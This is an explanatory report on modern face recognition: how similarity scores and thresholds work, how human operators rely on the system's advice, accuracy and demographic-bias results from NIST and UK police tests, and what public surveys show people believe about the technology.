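# What people know about modern face recognition, and how it affects their use of its advice

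## How a face recognition system advises a person

A face recognition system is software that compares images of faces and reports whether, or how strongly, they appear to show the same person. Border agencies use these systems to check travellers against their passports, passport offices to catch people who apply twice under different names, and police forces to identify people caught on camera. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe built a "man-machine" system in which a person marked landmarks on each photograph by hand and a computer compared twenty distances between them. The modern kind dates from 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a deep neural network (a many-layered program that learns from examples which patterns matter) on several million photographs of 4,030 people. Over the next decade, most suppliers replaced their hand-designed methods with such networks,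 and on good photographs the best of them now make far fewer mistakes than most people do.

A person still makes the final decision in much face recognition work. Automated passport gates in the United Kingdom and the European Union, for example, need a human supervisor to confirm the system's correct decisions and override its wrong ones (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*). The software's output therefore serves as advice to the operator, meaning anyone who uses or checks that output as part of a job. This arrangement works only if operators accept good advice and catch bad advice. It is far from obvious that they can, or that knowing more about the system would help them.

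### From two photographs to a verdict

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the US National Academies, describes how a system processes a traveller's passport photograph and a picture just taken by the camera at the gate. A detector finds the face in each image, then turns, crops and shrinks it, typically to a square between 112 and 256 pixels wide, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A neural network then passes the pixels through successive layers of weighted sums. Early layers respond to lines and edges, later ones to combinations of them, and the last layer outputs a list of numbers called a vector. During training, the developer feeds the network huge numbers of labelled photographs and adjusts its weights until pictures of one person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones, whatever the lighting, the pose or the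 years between the pictures.

Now there are two vectors, call them *a* and *b*, and the system has to say how alike they are. One common method treats each as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measures the angle between the arrows. The cosine of that angle,

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. This number is the similarity score. To get from a score to an answer, the system compares it with a threshold and reports a match if the score reaches it.

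A small change in the threshold can change a system's answers. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports the scores a neural network gave a set of test pairs, using a threshold of 0.4. The mismatch pairs (images of two different people) scored between −0.12 and 0.39, with an average of 0.15. The match pairs (two images of one person) scored between 0.42 and 0.84, with an average of 0.67. The network therefore classified every pair correctly, though some only narrowly. If the threshold were 0.45, at least one match pair would fall below it (a missed match), and if it were 0.35, at least two mismatch pairs would pass (false matches).

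With harder photographs or a weaker network, the two ranges overlap, and no threshold sorts every pair correctly. *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*, by Noyes and Hill, gives an example of such a system. If its owner tolerates false matches on 10 per cent of mismatch pairs, it misses 13 per cent of match pairs. Cutting false matches to 1 per cent raises the misses to 30 per cent, and cutting them to 0.1 per cent raises the misses to 53 per cent. Guidelines from Frontex, the EU's border agency, allow passport gates no more than 0.1 per cent false matches and 5 per cent missed matches, so this system would fail. Current systems do far better, but their owners face the same trade-off. At a gate, a false match lets somebody through on another person's passport, while a missed match sends an honest traveller to a desk, so owners set a high threshold.

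The score is not a probability, so 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the faces belong to one person. Each developer uses its own scale, and the National Academies list scales running from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3. Some developers push nearly all scores to the two ends of the scale, which makes ordinary results look decisive. A low score is also ambiguous, because a blurred photograph of the right person can score as low as a sharp photograph of a stranger. Operators sometimes assume that a score means the same thing on every system, and the National Academies warn that this can bias the human review that follows.

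### Gates, databases and watchlists

A passport gate makes a one-to-one check, comparing two images to test the identity a traveller claims. A one-to-many search starts without a claimed identity and compares one image with every entry in a database. At one false match per thousand comparisons, the most that Frontex allows at a gate, searching a million photographs would produce about a thousand false matches. Searches that automatically report matches therefore need a much stricter threshold.

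Police use one-to-many searches in two different ways, both of which Noyes and Hill describe at South Wales Police. In "Locate" mode, cameras scan a live crowd against a watchlist, and the system alerts an officer when a passing face scores high enough for similarity to one on the list. The officer compares the two images and decides whether to stop the person. In "Identify" mode, an investigator submits a single picture, such as a still from a security camera, and gets back the 200 most similar faces from the custody database.

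The second mode typically runs without a threshold, so it returns a set number of faces whether or not the wanted person is in the database. If the person isn't there, the list contains only wrong people, ranked by resemblance. The reviewer alone must then recognize that none of them match, and the National Academies note that the reviewer may be untrained and short of time.

A face recognition system can present its advice as a verdict alone, a score or a ranked list of candidates, and each gives the person different information. A verdict hides how close the call was: in the test set above, the pair at 0.42 and the pair at 0.84 would both come back as "match". Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave volunteers either the verdict or the score from a highly accurate system. Overall accuracy was equal,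 but the people who saw only verdicts were more inclined to answer "match" and were over-confident on the difficult pairs. A ranked list does not explicitly recommend anyone, but its order is a hint, and some displays add a figure beside each face. Italian police search their databases with a system of this kind, and Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, compared layouts with and without percentages. Given what the scores are, showing them as percentages invites people to misread them.

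### The person as a check

People are very good at recognising faces they know. *Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections* used tiny, blurred faces of bystanders, recovered from the reflections in a photographed person's eyes. Viewers who knew the bystanders matched them correctly 84 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for viewers who did not.

Operators almost always deal with strangers. Judging whether two images show the same unfamiliar person, known as unfamiliar face matching, is much harder than it feels, and error rates are commonly 10 to 30 per cent. Many of these errors occur because the photographs were taken at different times. *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* describes a 2013 experiment in which people recognised 90 per cent of match pairs when both pictures came from the same day, but 70 per cent when they were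 taken months apart. *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching* reports an error rate of about 30 per cent when people pick a face out of a line-up of ten, even with good photographs taken on the same day.

Professionals also make errors when matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney passport office, who averaged more than eight years in the job. Thirty officers sat at their desks while students walked up and presented photo-ID, some of it showing another student. The officers wrongly rejected 6 per cent of the valid photographs and accepted 14 per cent of the fraudulent ones. The conditions made the task easier, since the valid photographs were only days old and each impostor came from a small, varied group of students, whereas a real fraudster can look for a close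 double.

The officers also took the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of 40 pairs of faces. They averaged 79.2 per cent correct, close enough to the general population's norm of 81.3 per cent that the difference could easily be due to chance. Years of service did not predict accuracy on any of the tests. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (Lander, Bruce and Bindemann, 2018) reports that individual officers' Glasgow scores ranged from below 60 to 95 per cent. The lowest scorer had over 20 years' experience, and the highest was one of the newest recruits. White and colleagues suspect that officers do not learn from practice because they rarely find out when they were wrong, and that the ease of recognising friends may hide from them how hard the task is. The passport office responded by introducing face matching tests when it recruits, according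 to Asian Scientist's *Passport Staff Miss One In Seven Fake IDs* (2014).

Good face recognition software can make the person's job harder, because a search of a million photographs finds strangers who look very like the target, and the person has to tell them apart. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to pick out the applicant from lists of eight candidates produced by a real passport search, or to say that the applicant was absent. Passport staff who checked such lists daily got 48.1 per cent right, and untrained participants got 47.6 per cent. Seven specialist examiners got 69.1 per cent, so expertise exists, though the experiment doesn't show whether theirs came from talent or training. The applicant appeared in half the lists, far more often than a fraudulent duplicate would in practice, and people are more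 likely to miss rare targets.

Police pictures are often worse than passport photographs. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of face images in which one image was sharp and the other had as few as 5 pixels between the eyes. They chose difficult pairs, which showed either different people whom an algorithm scored as similar or one person in two images that it scored as dissimilar. They then ran the same algorithm on the degraded pairs.

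| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's certainty | Algorithm correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Certainty is scored as 100 for a plain yes or no, 50 for "probably" and 0 for "unsure". It barely changed while accuracy fell sharply. The accuracy of 35.9 per cent can't be compared directly with guessing, because "unsure" was an allowed answer but never a correct one. The certainty figure implies that fewer than 30 per cent of answers at that resolution were "unsure", so people who gave another answer were right about half the time at best. The algorithm was still nearly faultless at 10 pixels, but at 5 it declared a match for about two thirds of the mismatch pairs. Each row is based on only 64 pairs, and the participants were not professionals,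 so the exact resolution at which accuracy broke down should not be assumed to apply to a police unit.

### Knowing, trusting and following

Calibrated reliance is following advice to the degree that its actual reliability in the case at hand warrants. The last two rows illustrate two ways of failing at this, and the same person can make both mistakes. At 10 pixels, the algorithm was 95 per cent accurate and the person 51 per cent, so a person should nearly always follow its advice. Overruling it there on a hunch is under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that should have been followed. At 5 pixels, the algorithm's advice does not warrant that much trust. Accepting a false match there because the system is "95 per cent accurate" is over-reliance, which means following advice that should have been rejected.

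In experiments, people have both rejected correct advice from a face recognition system and been swayed by meaningless confidence scores. The system in the study by Mueller and colleagues was right on every pair, but no participant scored 100 per cent, which they could have done by copying it. In Stewart and Kukucka (2025), *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 149 participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, shown with confidence scores that the researchers had assigned at random. Participants tended to judge the candidate with the high score to look most like the perpetrator.

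Knowledge of a face recognition system, trust in it and reliance on its advice are different things, so saying that people misunderstand the system is a separate explanation of such results from saying that they trust it too little or too much. Knowledge consists of true beliefs about what the score means, how often the system errs and which photographs it handles badly. Trust is a readiness to depend on the system, and it can be strong in someone who knows nothing about thresholds. Reliance is what the person does with the advice. An officer might know that blurred images cause false matches, distrust the software on principle, and still accept its suggestion at the end of a long shift.

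Researchers can measure knowledge or trust with a questionnaire. They can best measure reliance by having a person answer first alone and again after seeing the system's advice, because a correct final answer may be one the person would have given anyway. For the same reason, aided accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct after people see the advice, does not by itself show how much anyone relied on it. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that volunteers' trust rose after they had worked through a face matching task with a simulated system's help. The paper suggests that professionals who use such systems regularly may trust them more than these volunteers did, but this is speculation, because the volunteers were novices recruited online.

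## What tests show current systems can and cannot do

Between 2015 and 2017, face recognition software improved from the level of an ordinary person to that of an expert. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates, Hu and colleagues, 2018) tested forensic examiners, students and four neural networks on the same 20 difficult pairs of faces. The 57 examiners compare faces professionally for investigations and courts. The score is the chance that a pair showing the same person gets a higher similarity rating than a pair showing two different people, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The median examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. A network from 2015 also scored 0.68, one from 2016 scored 0.76, and the better of two from 2017 scored 0.96. Twenty pairs is a small test, but much larger tests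 show that the improvement continued.

The best-known tests of face recognition come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers volunteer their software, and NIST runs it on private collections of photographs. It sets each system's threshold to allow a chosen rate of false matches, then counts the matches the system misses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) collects recent results. In March 2026, the best system at comparing two mugshots missed one matching pair in 500, at a threshold that let through one false match in a million. In early 2025, the best system at searching 1.6 million mugshots missed about one in 2,000 of the people who were in the database, and returned a false match in about one in 300 searches for people who weren't. Errors in this search had fallen by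 a factor of five since 2020.

Those scores come from the top-ranked systems, and a buyer may get a lower-ranked one. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (2026) describes a system that ranked 112th among more than 350 on border photographs and missed 1.08 per cent of match pairs at the one-in-a-million setting. Suppliers tend to advertise their rank, but an operator can't work out from a rank how often the system errs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), for example, announced top results in NIST's latest benchmark in August.

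Image type matters at least as much as the choice of system. When the system that did best on mugshots searched visa photographs for people photographed at a kiosk, it missed about one in 30. The Federation of American Scientists calls this an 18-fold increase over a miss rate of one in 500 for mugshots, but elsewhere it gives the mugshot rate as one in 2,000. The rate of one in 30 is therefore safer to quote than the 18-fold increase.

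### Tests of the systems UK police use

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tests the products that police forces use. Its test set contains photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. Some of the photographs are custody-style portraits, and the rest are phone pictures, ordinary snapshots and selfies. The laboratory searched for these people among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It made about 3,500 searches with the person's photograph in the database and about 3,900 without it.

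*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) tested the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) tested the software for a new national service. With no minimum match score set, the NEC and Idemia software ranked the right person first in every search for someone in the database, and the Cognitec software did so in 3,510 of 3,513.

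Mansfield also tested NEC's software on video of volunteers, who walked past police cameras about 4,000 times in central London and Cardiff. He later ran the footage against a watchlist. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised the volunteers on 89 per cent of passes. It produced 12 false alerts against a list of 178,000 photographs. Scaling this rate to a list of 10,000, he estimated one false alert per 6,000 passes. An earlier version, tested with a shorter list, had recognised 72 per cent and produced one false alert per thousand people.

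The table shows how the results depend on the threshold. "Missed" is the share of people in the database whom the system failed to return. "False" is the share of searches or passes involving people not in the database that produced a match.

| System and images | Photographs searched | Threshold | Missed | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in NIST's test, mugshots | 1.6 million | Set for 0.3% false | 0.05% | 0.3% |
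| NEC, live street video | 10,000 (scaled) | 0.60 | 11% | 0.017% |
| Cognitec, good still photographs | 180,000 | 0.90 | 8.1% | 0% |
| Cognitec, good still photographs | 180,000 | 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Cognitec, good still photographs | 180,000 | 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Cognitec, good still photographs | 180,000 | 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| Idemia, good still photographs | 180,000 | 3,500 | 0% | 0% |

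In Idemia's perfect result, the right person always scored at least 3,981 and the closest stranger never scored above 3,051, so any threshold in the gap between them sorted every search correctly. But the laboratory found that gap in the same photographs on which it reports the result, and new photographs could produce scores inside it. Even a system with a true miss rate of about one in 5,000 would have a roughly even chance of zero misses in 3,513 searches.

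### Why one accuracy figure misleads

*Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a UK government guide for the public, says that the software used on the Police National Database found the right person in 99 per cent of searches at the settings police use. This fits the table's row for a threshold of 0.80. If police use that threshold, the software also returned a false match in 2.7 per cent of searches for people who had no photo on file, an error that the 99 per cent figure doesn't cover and the guide doesn't mention.

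An officer can't judge how far to trust an alert from the two error rates alone, because that also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It produces about 9 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so slightly more than half of its alerts are wrong, even though it has classified 99.989 per cent of the crowd correctly. A system that never raised an alert would miss all 10 wanted people but classify 99.99 per cent of the crowd correctly.

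In general, if *p* is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alert rate, then

share of alerts that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With 100 wanted people in the same crowd, 90 per cent of alerts would be correct, compared with about 8 per cent if there were only one. The software and its threshold are the same in all three cases, so an officer can't work out the reliability of an alert from the supplier's figures alone.

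The number of false alerts also depends on the size of the crowd, so even a low error rate can produce several in a day. The government guide gives NEC's false alert rate as "at worst" one in 6,000. Mansfield estimated that 38,000 people passed the cameras on the busiest day in Oxford Street, and at that rate they would set off about six false alerts. Raising the threshold to 0.62 would reduce that to one or two, but would also lower the detection rate by about three percentage points.

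### Where systems still fail

Poor images remain the main problem. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors in searches to ageing, injury and bad photographs. For at least 5 per cent of images, the right person's score was too low to distinguish from a stranger's, so a human reviewer has to decide. Accuracy has risen a lot since then, but having fewer such cases doesn't make the remaining ones easier.

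The National Physical Laboratory's still photographs are much better than most police pictures. They have about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers usually took another picture if the first was blurred. Even so, in 13 of NEC's roughly 4,000 searches, the right person scored lower than the highest-scoring stranger in any search. Typical causes were reflections in glasses and shadows over the eyes. The right person still came first in all 13, but a threshold strict enough to exclude every stranger would also have excluded the right person in those searches.

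Pose is another weakness. Paravision's *White Paper* (2020) reports that its system was the best in the world at searching with side views, yet it missed 39 per cent of them at a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent. Current systems may do better. On the street, pose and face size depend partly on the camera's position. In Cardiff, extreme heat disabled the cameras during Mansfield's test, and the replacement captured smaller faces at worse angles. Recognition fell until the testers relaxed the rules for which faces the system would process. Relaxing the same rules for the London footage also improved recognition, but the extra faces were of poorer quality and produced more false matches.

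On the busiest day, the system recognised 91 per cent of passes by people taller than 170 centimetres but only 77 per cent of passes by shorter people, presumably because others in the crowd blocked the camera's view of them. An officer who watches only the alerts cannot notice this difference.

The laboratory photographed its volunteers over one or two days, so its results don't show how ageing affects accuracy. Custody photographs can be much older, and the government guide describes a case in which police matched a suspect on CCTV to one taken 14 years before. The software can therefore sometimes match a face despite ageing, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it fails.

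Face recognition software can mistake one identical twin for the other, and better cameras won't fix this. The volunteers included one pair of identical twins. When both were in the database, NEC's software always ranked the right twin first and the other second. But the score between the twins was between 0.7 and 0.8, typical of two photographs of one person. If only one twin had been in the database, a search for the other would probably have returned a false match with a convincing score. Cognitec's and Idemia's software also gave the twins scores in the range of true matches, and the laboratory left those comparisons out of its false-match rates.

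People who are not in the database are more likely to be falsely matched as it grows. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, over 100 times as many as in the test. Mansfield assumed that false matches fall in proportion as the list gets shorter. If they also rise in proportion as it gets longer, Cognitec's rate of 0.2 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because false matches cluster on a few people. One volunteer in the NEC test resembled five different strangers closely enough to pass the default threshold. Even allowing for this, the rates in the table look too optimistic for a national search.

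### Demographic differences

Earlier systems made far more errors on some groups than on others, and it is disputed whether current ones still do. In a 2026 article republished by the University of Reading, the psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray argue that the systems now used in the UK, the US and some other countries are no less accurate on non-white faces. They point out that the leading algorithms in NIST's tests have only slightly higher false-match rates for non-white faces, all below 0.5 per cent.

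The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software, which is in police use, found that false matches were more common for some groups than others. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false match for 0.04 per cent of white volunteers, 4.0 per cent of Asian volunteers and 5.5 per cent of Black volunteers. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so 9.9 per cent is an uncertain estimate, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

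At the stricter threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches. However, among volunteers who were in the database, it missed 13 per cent of Black people, 9 per cent of white people and 2 per cent of Asian people. Asian people therefore had a much higher false-match rate than white people at the looser threshold, but the lowest miss rate at the stricter one. Whether the system is biased depends on the threshold and the type of error.

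Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that police use a 2020 version, which Cognitec has since updated several times. Ritchie and Gray's claim fits Idemia's newer algorithm much better. It made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981. Differences appear outside that range, and at 7,727 it found 95.3 per cent of Black men but 90.2 per cent of Black women. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the recommended settings will draw on these results. However, police do not always welcome a setting that reduces bias. Liberty Investigates reports that forces complained that a measure against the Cognitec bias produced fewer potential suspects, and got it overturned.

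A test can also find no significant difference because it produced too few errors to compare. At NEC's default threshold of 0.6, 3 Black, 4 Asian and no white volunteers triggered false alerts, which is too few people to show either equality or bias. At 0.56, the count rose to 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 white volunteers, and the difference became significant. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences for another live system at two of three thresholds, but this is weak evidence of equal performance if there were few errors at those thresholds.

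NIST has far more data and still finds large differences in false-match rates between groups. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the ten best systems produced on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. Missed matches varied much less. For the top system in March 2025, the false-match rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Some of these differences may come from small groups, different cameras or wrongly labelled photographs. The chief scientist of one supplier told the federation that the ratio between racial groups is about 1.5 in practice, though he has an interest in a low number.

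Ritchie and Gray's 0.5 per cent is consistent with these ratios, since one rate can be 23 times another and still be tiny. The ratio matters more when errors are common, as they are with poor images, very large databases or low thresholds. The federation also reports some evidence that the gap itself widens as the task gets harder.

In a database search, a false match harms the person whose photograph comes back. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as those they arrest. White men accounted for 69 per cent of arrests in the six groups it considered, but only 29 per cent of the top-ranked false matches at a Cognitec threshold of 0.7. Asian men accounted for 7 per cent of arrests and 27 per cent of those false matches. In some of the laboratory's examples, the mix of people police searched for changed the balance of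 false matches between groups more than the software's bias did.

### Whether people and systems find the same faces alike

A human check works best if the person and the software make different mistakes. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial systems on pairs of photographs in which they had altered one to make the person appear to be of another sex or race. The systems declared matches that people would not, and the systems that did best on ordinary pairs made such matches most often. But people and systems tended to have trouble with the same ordinary pairs.

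The University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* describes a 2026 study in which Ahmed Abbasi and colleagues compared commercial and open-source systems with the judgements of 4,000 people, using 329 standardised photographs. People and software generally agreed on which faces looked alike. People with a natural talent for recognising faces agreed with the software at least 15 per cent more often than others did. The systems often disagreed with one another, so a person who knows how one product behaves may not be able to predict how another will.

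When a search returns the wrong person, it is usually because that person resembles the target. If human reviewers see the same resemblance, the software's worst errors will often look right to them too, although they should easily reject a false match who appears to be of the wrong sex or race. Reviewers can still do detective work that goes beyond comparing faces, such as checking the suspect's height or where the candidate was that day.

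### Whether test results carry over to the street

In response to worries about police use, the government guide cites results from NIST and the National Physical Laboratory, as do Ritchie and Gray. The Federation of American Scientists objects that such tests often overstate how well systems perform in the real world. It estimates that identification from poor images may produce many orders of magnitude more errors than a tightly controlled one-to-one check. Nobody can measure the gap properly because there is no large collection of difficult photographs with reliable identities and demographic information.

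The optimists have a fairly good case about live cameras. Mansfield used real police equipment in real crowds, and people could wear sunglasses and hats. His volunteers agreed to walk through the camera's view without looking down at their phones, which a wanted person might not do. The result therefore probably overstates how many people on a watchlist the system would catch. The volunteers' cooperation gives less reason to doubt the false alert rate, because most passers-by aren't trying to hide.

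The evidence of accuracy is much weaker for searches made after a crime. Those typically start with pictures from CCTV, doorbells, dashcams or social media, while the laboratory tested the Cognitec and Idemia software on sharp photographs of willing people. The experiment by Merino and colleagues suggested that low resolution alone might not matter much until it is extreme. But a real search may combine low resolution with a bad angle, a hood and an old custody photograph, and separate tests of each problem don't show their combined effect. Mansfield recommended further testing on poor images and ageing. Until someone does that, an officer who searches the national database with a doorbell picture can't assume that the published 99 per cent figure applies.

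## What surveys show the public knows and believes

Surveys about face recognition seldom measure what people know about it. Researchers mostly ask whether people have heard of the technology, how well informed they feel, whether they think it is accurate, and whether they approve of its use. Someone who has heard a lot about police cameras, feels well informed and approves of them may still not know that searching a large database needs a stricter match threshold than a passport gate does.

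Test results can confirm or refute only one of these four answers, the belief about accuracy, and only if the question names a task. "Is face recognition accurate?" has no correct answer, because accuracy depends on the algorithm and the task. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues, 2021) reports that when NIST tested 274 algorithms on database searches, the share of searches that missed a person who was in the database ranged from 0.15 to 99.99 per cent. The top-ranked algorithm missed about 1 per cent or less in five of the eight tests, but nearly 17 per cent in another.

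### Having heard of it and feeling informed

Nearly everybody has heard of face recognition. *Facial Recognition* (2020) surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, the UK and the US, and found that 8.1 per cent had not heard of it. In June 2019, the Pew Research Center found that 86 per cent of 4,272 American adults had heard at least something about it, including 25 per cent who had heard a lot. By January 2025, only 2 per cent of people in England and Wales said they had never heard of it, according to the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). Its sample of 3,920 people is one of the better ones in this field, because the researchers drew it at random from a large panel instead of letting people volunteer.

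Fewer people know about police use of face recognition. In the Home Office survey, 50 per cent had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about the technology in general, but only 25 per cent had heard that much about its use in policing, and 11 per cent had never heard of police using it. Just 26 per cent were familiar with the most common kind, searching a database for a face from CCTV after a crime. A third had never heard of officers using a phone to check the identity of someone they had stopped.

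People also seem to guess at how police use face recognition. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commissioned a survey of 3,216 people in February 2025. Almost half expected police to be using live face recognition cameras in every setting on a list that included protests, large events, parks and shops, though only a few forces had them at the time. People in London and South Wales, where police had used them for years, had much the same beliefs about police practice as people elsewhere.

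Most people don't claim to know much about face recognition. Ritchie and colleagues surveyed people in the UK, Australia and the US around the start of 2020. About 31 per cent either did not know that their country used face recognition or knew only that it did. In each country, people most often said they knew "a little". In January 2026, Ritchie and Gray surveyed 1,001 people in England and Wales, and about 10 per cent felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when the technology is used. This survey had not been peer reviewed when they wrote about it in a University of Reading article, and no reviewed version seems to have appeared since.

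This 10 per cent doesn't show that public confidence has grown, though it may have. Ritchie and Gray call the figure a jump from their earlier study, in which many people in the UK focus groups thought the technology was science fiction, but a survey answer isn't comparable with a remark in a discussion. Before those discussions, two of the 20 UK participants (10 per cent) had said they felt knowledgeable.

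People who have heard more about face recognition tend to think more highly of it. In Pew's survey, 40 per cent of those who had heard a lot thought it "very effective" at identifying people, compared with 18 per cent of those who had heard only a little. The first group may have been better informed, or may have been repeating what enthusiasts say. Pew didn't ask anything that would show which.

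### Thinking it accurate

Ritchie and colleagues asked the most specific questions about accuracy. They surveyed 1,107 people in the UK, 1,001 in Australia and 1,016 in the US, recruiting most of them through websites that pay research participants. They asked participants to think about software that searches a database of many people for a target person, and to rate its accuracy from 1 to 6. They counted ratings of 4 or higher as "accurate".

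On this measure, 74 per cent of respondents thought the software was accurate at identifying the correct person from a database, and 56 per cent thought it was accurate at recognising the same person across changes in appearance (50 per cent in the UK, 57 per cent in Australia and 60 per cent in the US).

Ritchie and colleagues take the difference between the two answers as a sign of confusion, because a suspect's picture always differs somewhat from the one in the database. They are right about that, but "changes in appearance" might make people think of a new beard, a disguise or ten more years of age. It is reasonable to expect more errors in those cases than with two ordinary photographs taken a month apart. The questions also didn't specify the quality of the picture or the size of the database. A person who doubted the software was too pessimistic if they imagined a passport photograph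 and the best system of the time, but may have been right if they imagined a grainy still from a petrol station camera.

Other surveys asked vaguer questions. The table shows their results beside those of Ritchie and colleagues. It includes *U.S. Adult Perspectives on Facial Images, DNA, and Other Biometrics*, a survey whose questions resembled Pew's.

| Survey | Sample | Statement or task | Share agreeing |
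|---|---|---|---|
| Ritchie and colleagues | 3,124, UK, Australia and US | Accurate at finding the correct person in a database | 74% |
| Ritchie and colleagues | 3,124, UK, Australia and US | Accurate across changes in appearance | 56% |
| Pew Research Center | 4,272, US | At least somewhat effective at accurately identifying people | 73% |
| *U.S. Adult Perspectives* | 4,048, US | Somewhat or very effective at accurately identifying people | 82% |
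| ICO | 3,216, UK | "Facial recognition technology is accurate" | 49% |
| Home Office survey | 3,920, England and Wales | More accurate and reliable than police officers (chosen from a list of benefits) | 32% |

Wording accounts for much of the difference between the results in the table, so they don't show that belief in the technology has collapsed, or that Americans trust it far more than Britons do. The ICO's respondents could choose a neutral answer, and 36 per cent did, while only 13 per cent disagreed that the technology is accurate. Ritchie and colleagues deliberately left out a midpoint, so their participants had to choose a side. The 82 per cent is a share of the 3,794 people whose answers the researchers counted, and would be 77 per cent of the full sample.

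The Home Office figure of 32 per cent is even harder to interpret. The questionnaire, *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, gave people a list of possible benefits and told them to select all that applied. Someone who left "more accurate and reliable than police officers" unticked might think officers are better, have no opinion, or have ticked only the two benefits they cared about most. The option also doesn't specify a task. Software beats most officers at matching photographs of strangers, but an officer who has arrested a man several times may well be better at recognising him in a poor picture.

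In the same survey, 49 per cent of respondents ticked the risk of false identification as a concern, but only 19 per cent ticked "technology is not reliable or accurate". Many people evidently worried about false matches without thinking the software unreliable, perhaps because even a rare error can be frightening if it ends in an arrest. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reports an Opinium poll in which more than 60 per cent of Britons feared that the technology would wrongly implicate them. That result also does not show how often they think such errors happen.

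Ritchie and colleagues also asked people to compare face recognition with other ways of identifying people. Most thought it less accurate than DNA (83 per cent), fingerprints (68 per cent) and iris scans (56 per cent), and 64 per cent thought it more accurate than eyewitness testimony. The most common answer for voice recognition was that the two are about equally accurate. These answers can't properly be scored as right or wrong, because accuracy depends on the quality of the fingerprint or face image. A clean fingerprint taken at a police station, for example, is much better evidence than a smudge on a window. The belief about eyewitnesses is plausible, as witnesses have to rely on memory, but there was little direct evidence for it in 2020. In 2024, Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues wrote in *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* that nobody had yet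 used video to compare the accuracy of eyewitnesses and face recognition systems.

Participants also had to say how accurate the technology would need to be, in per cent, before they would agree to its use to identify anyone in society. About 77 per cent answered 90 or 100 per cent. The researchers didn't define accuracy, so the answers suggest that people want few errors but don't establish a particular standard. If a system that is "90 per cent accurate" raises a false alert for one innocent passer-by in ten, it would raise about 3,800 false alerts on a day when 38,000 people walk past the cameras in Oxford Street, which hardly anyone who answered "90" can have had in mind.

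### Approving of it

Approval depends mostly on who uses the software and for what purpose. In the 2020 survey, 89 per cent of participants agreed with police using it to search for people who have committed a crime, but only 25 per cent agreed with their using it to track citizens. In the Home Office survey, 64 per cent supported police use overall and 11 per cent opposed it. Support ranged from 81 per cent among people who trusted the police completely to 30 per cent among those who did not trust them at all.

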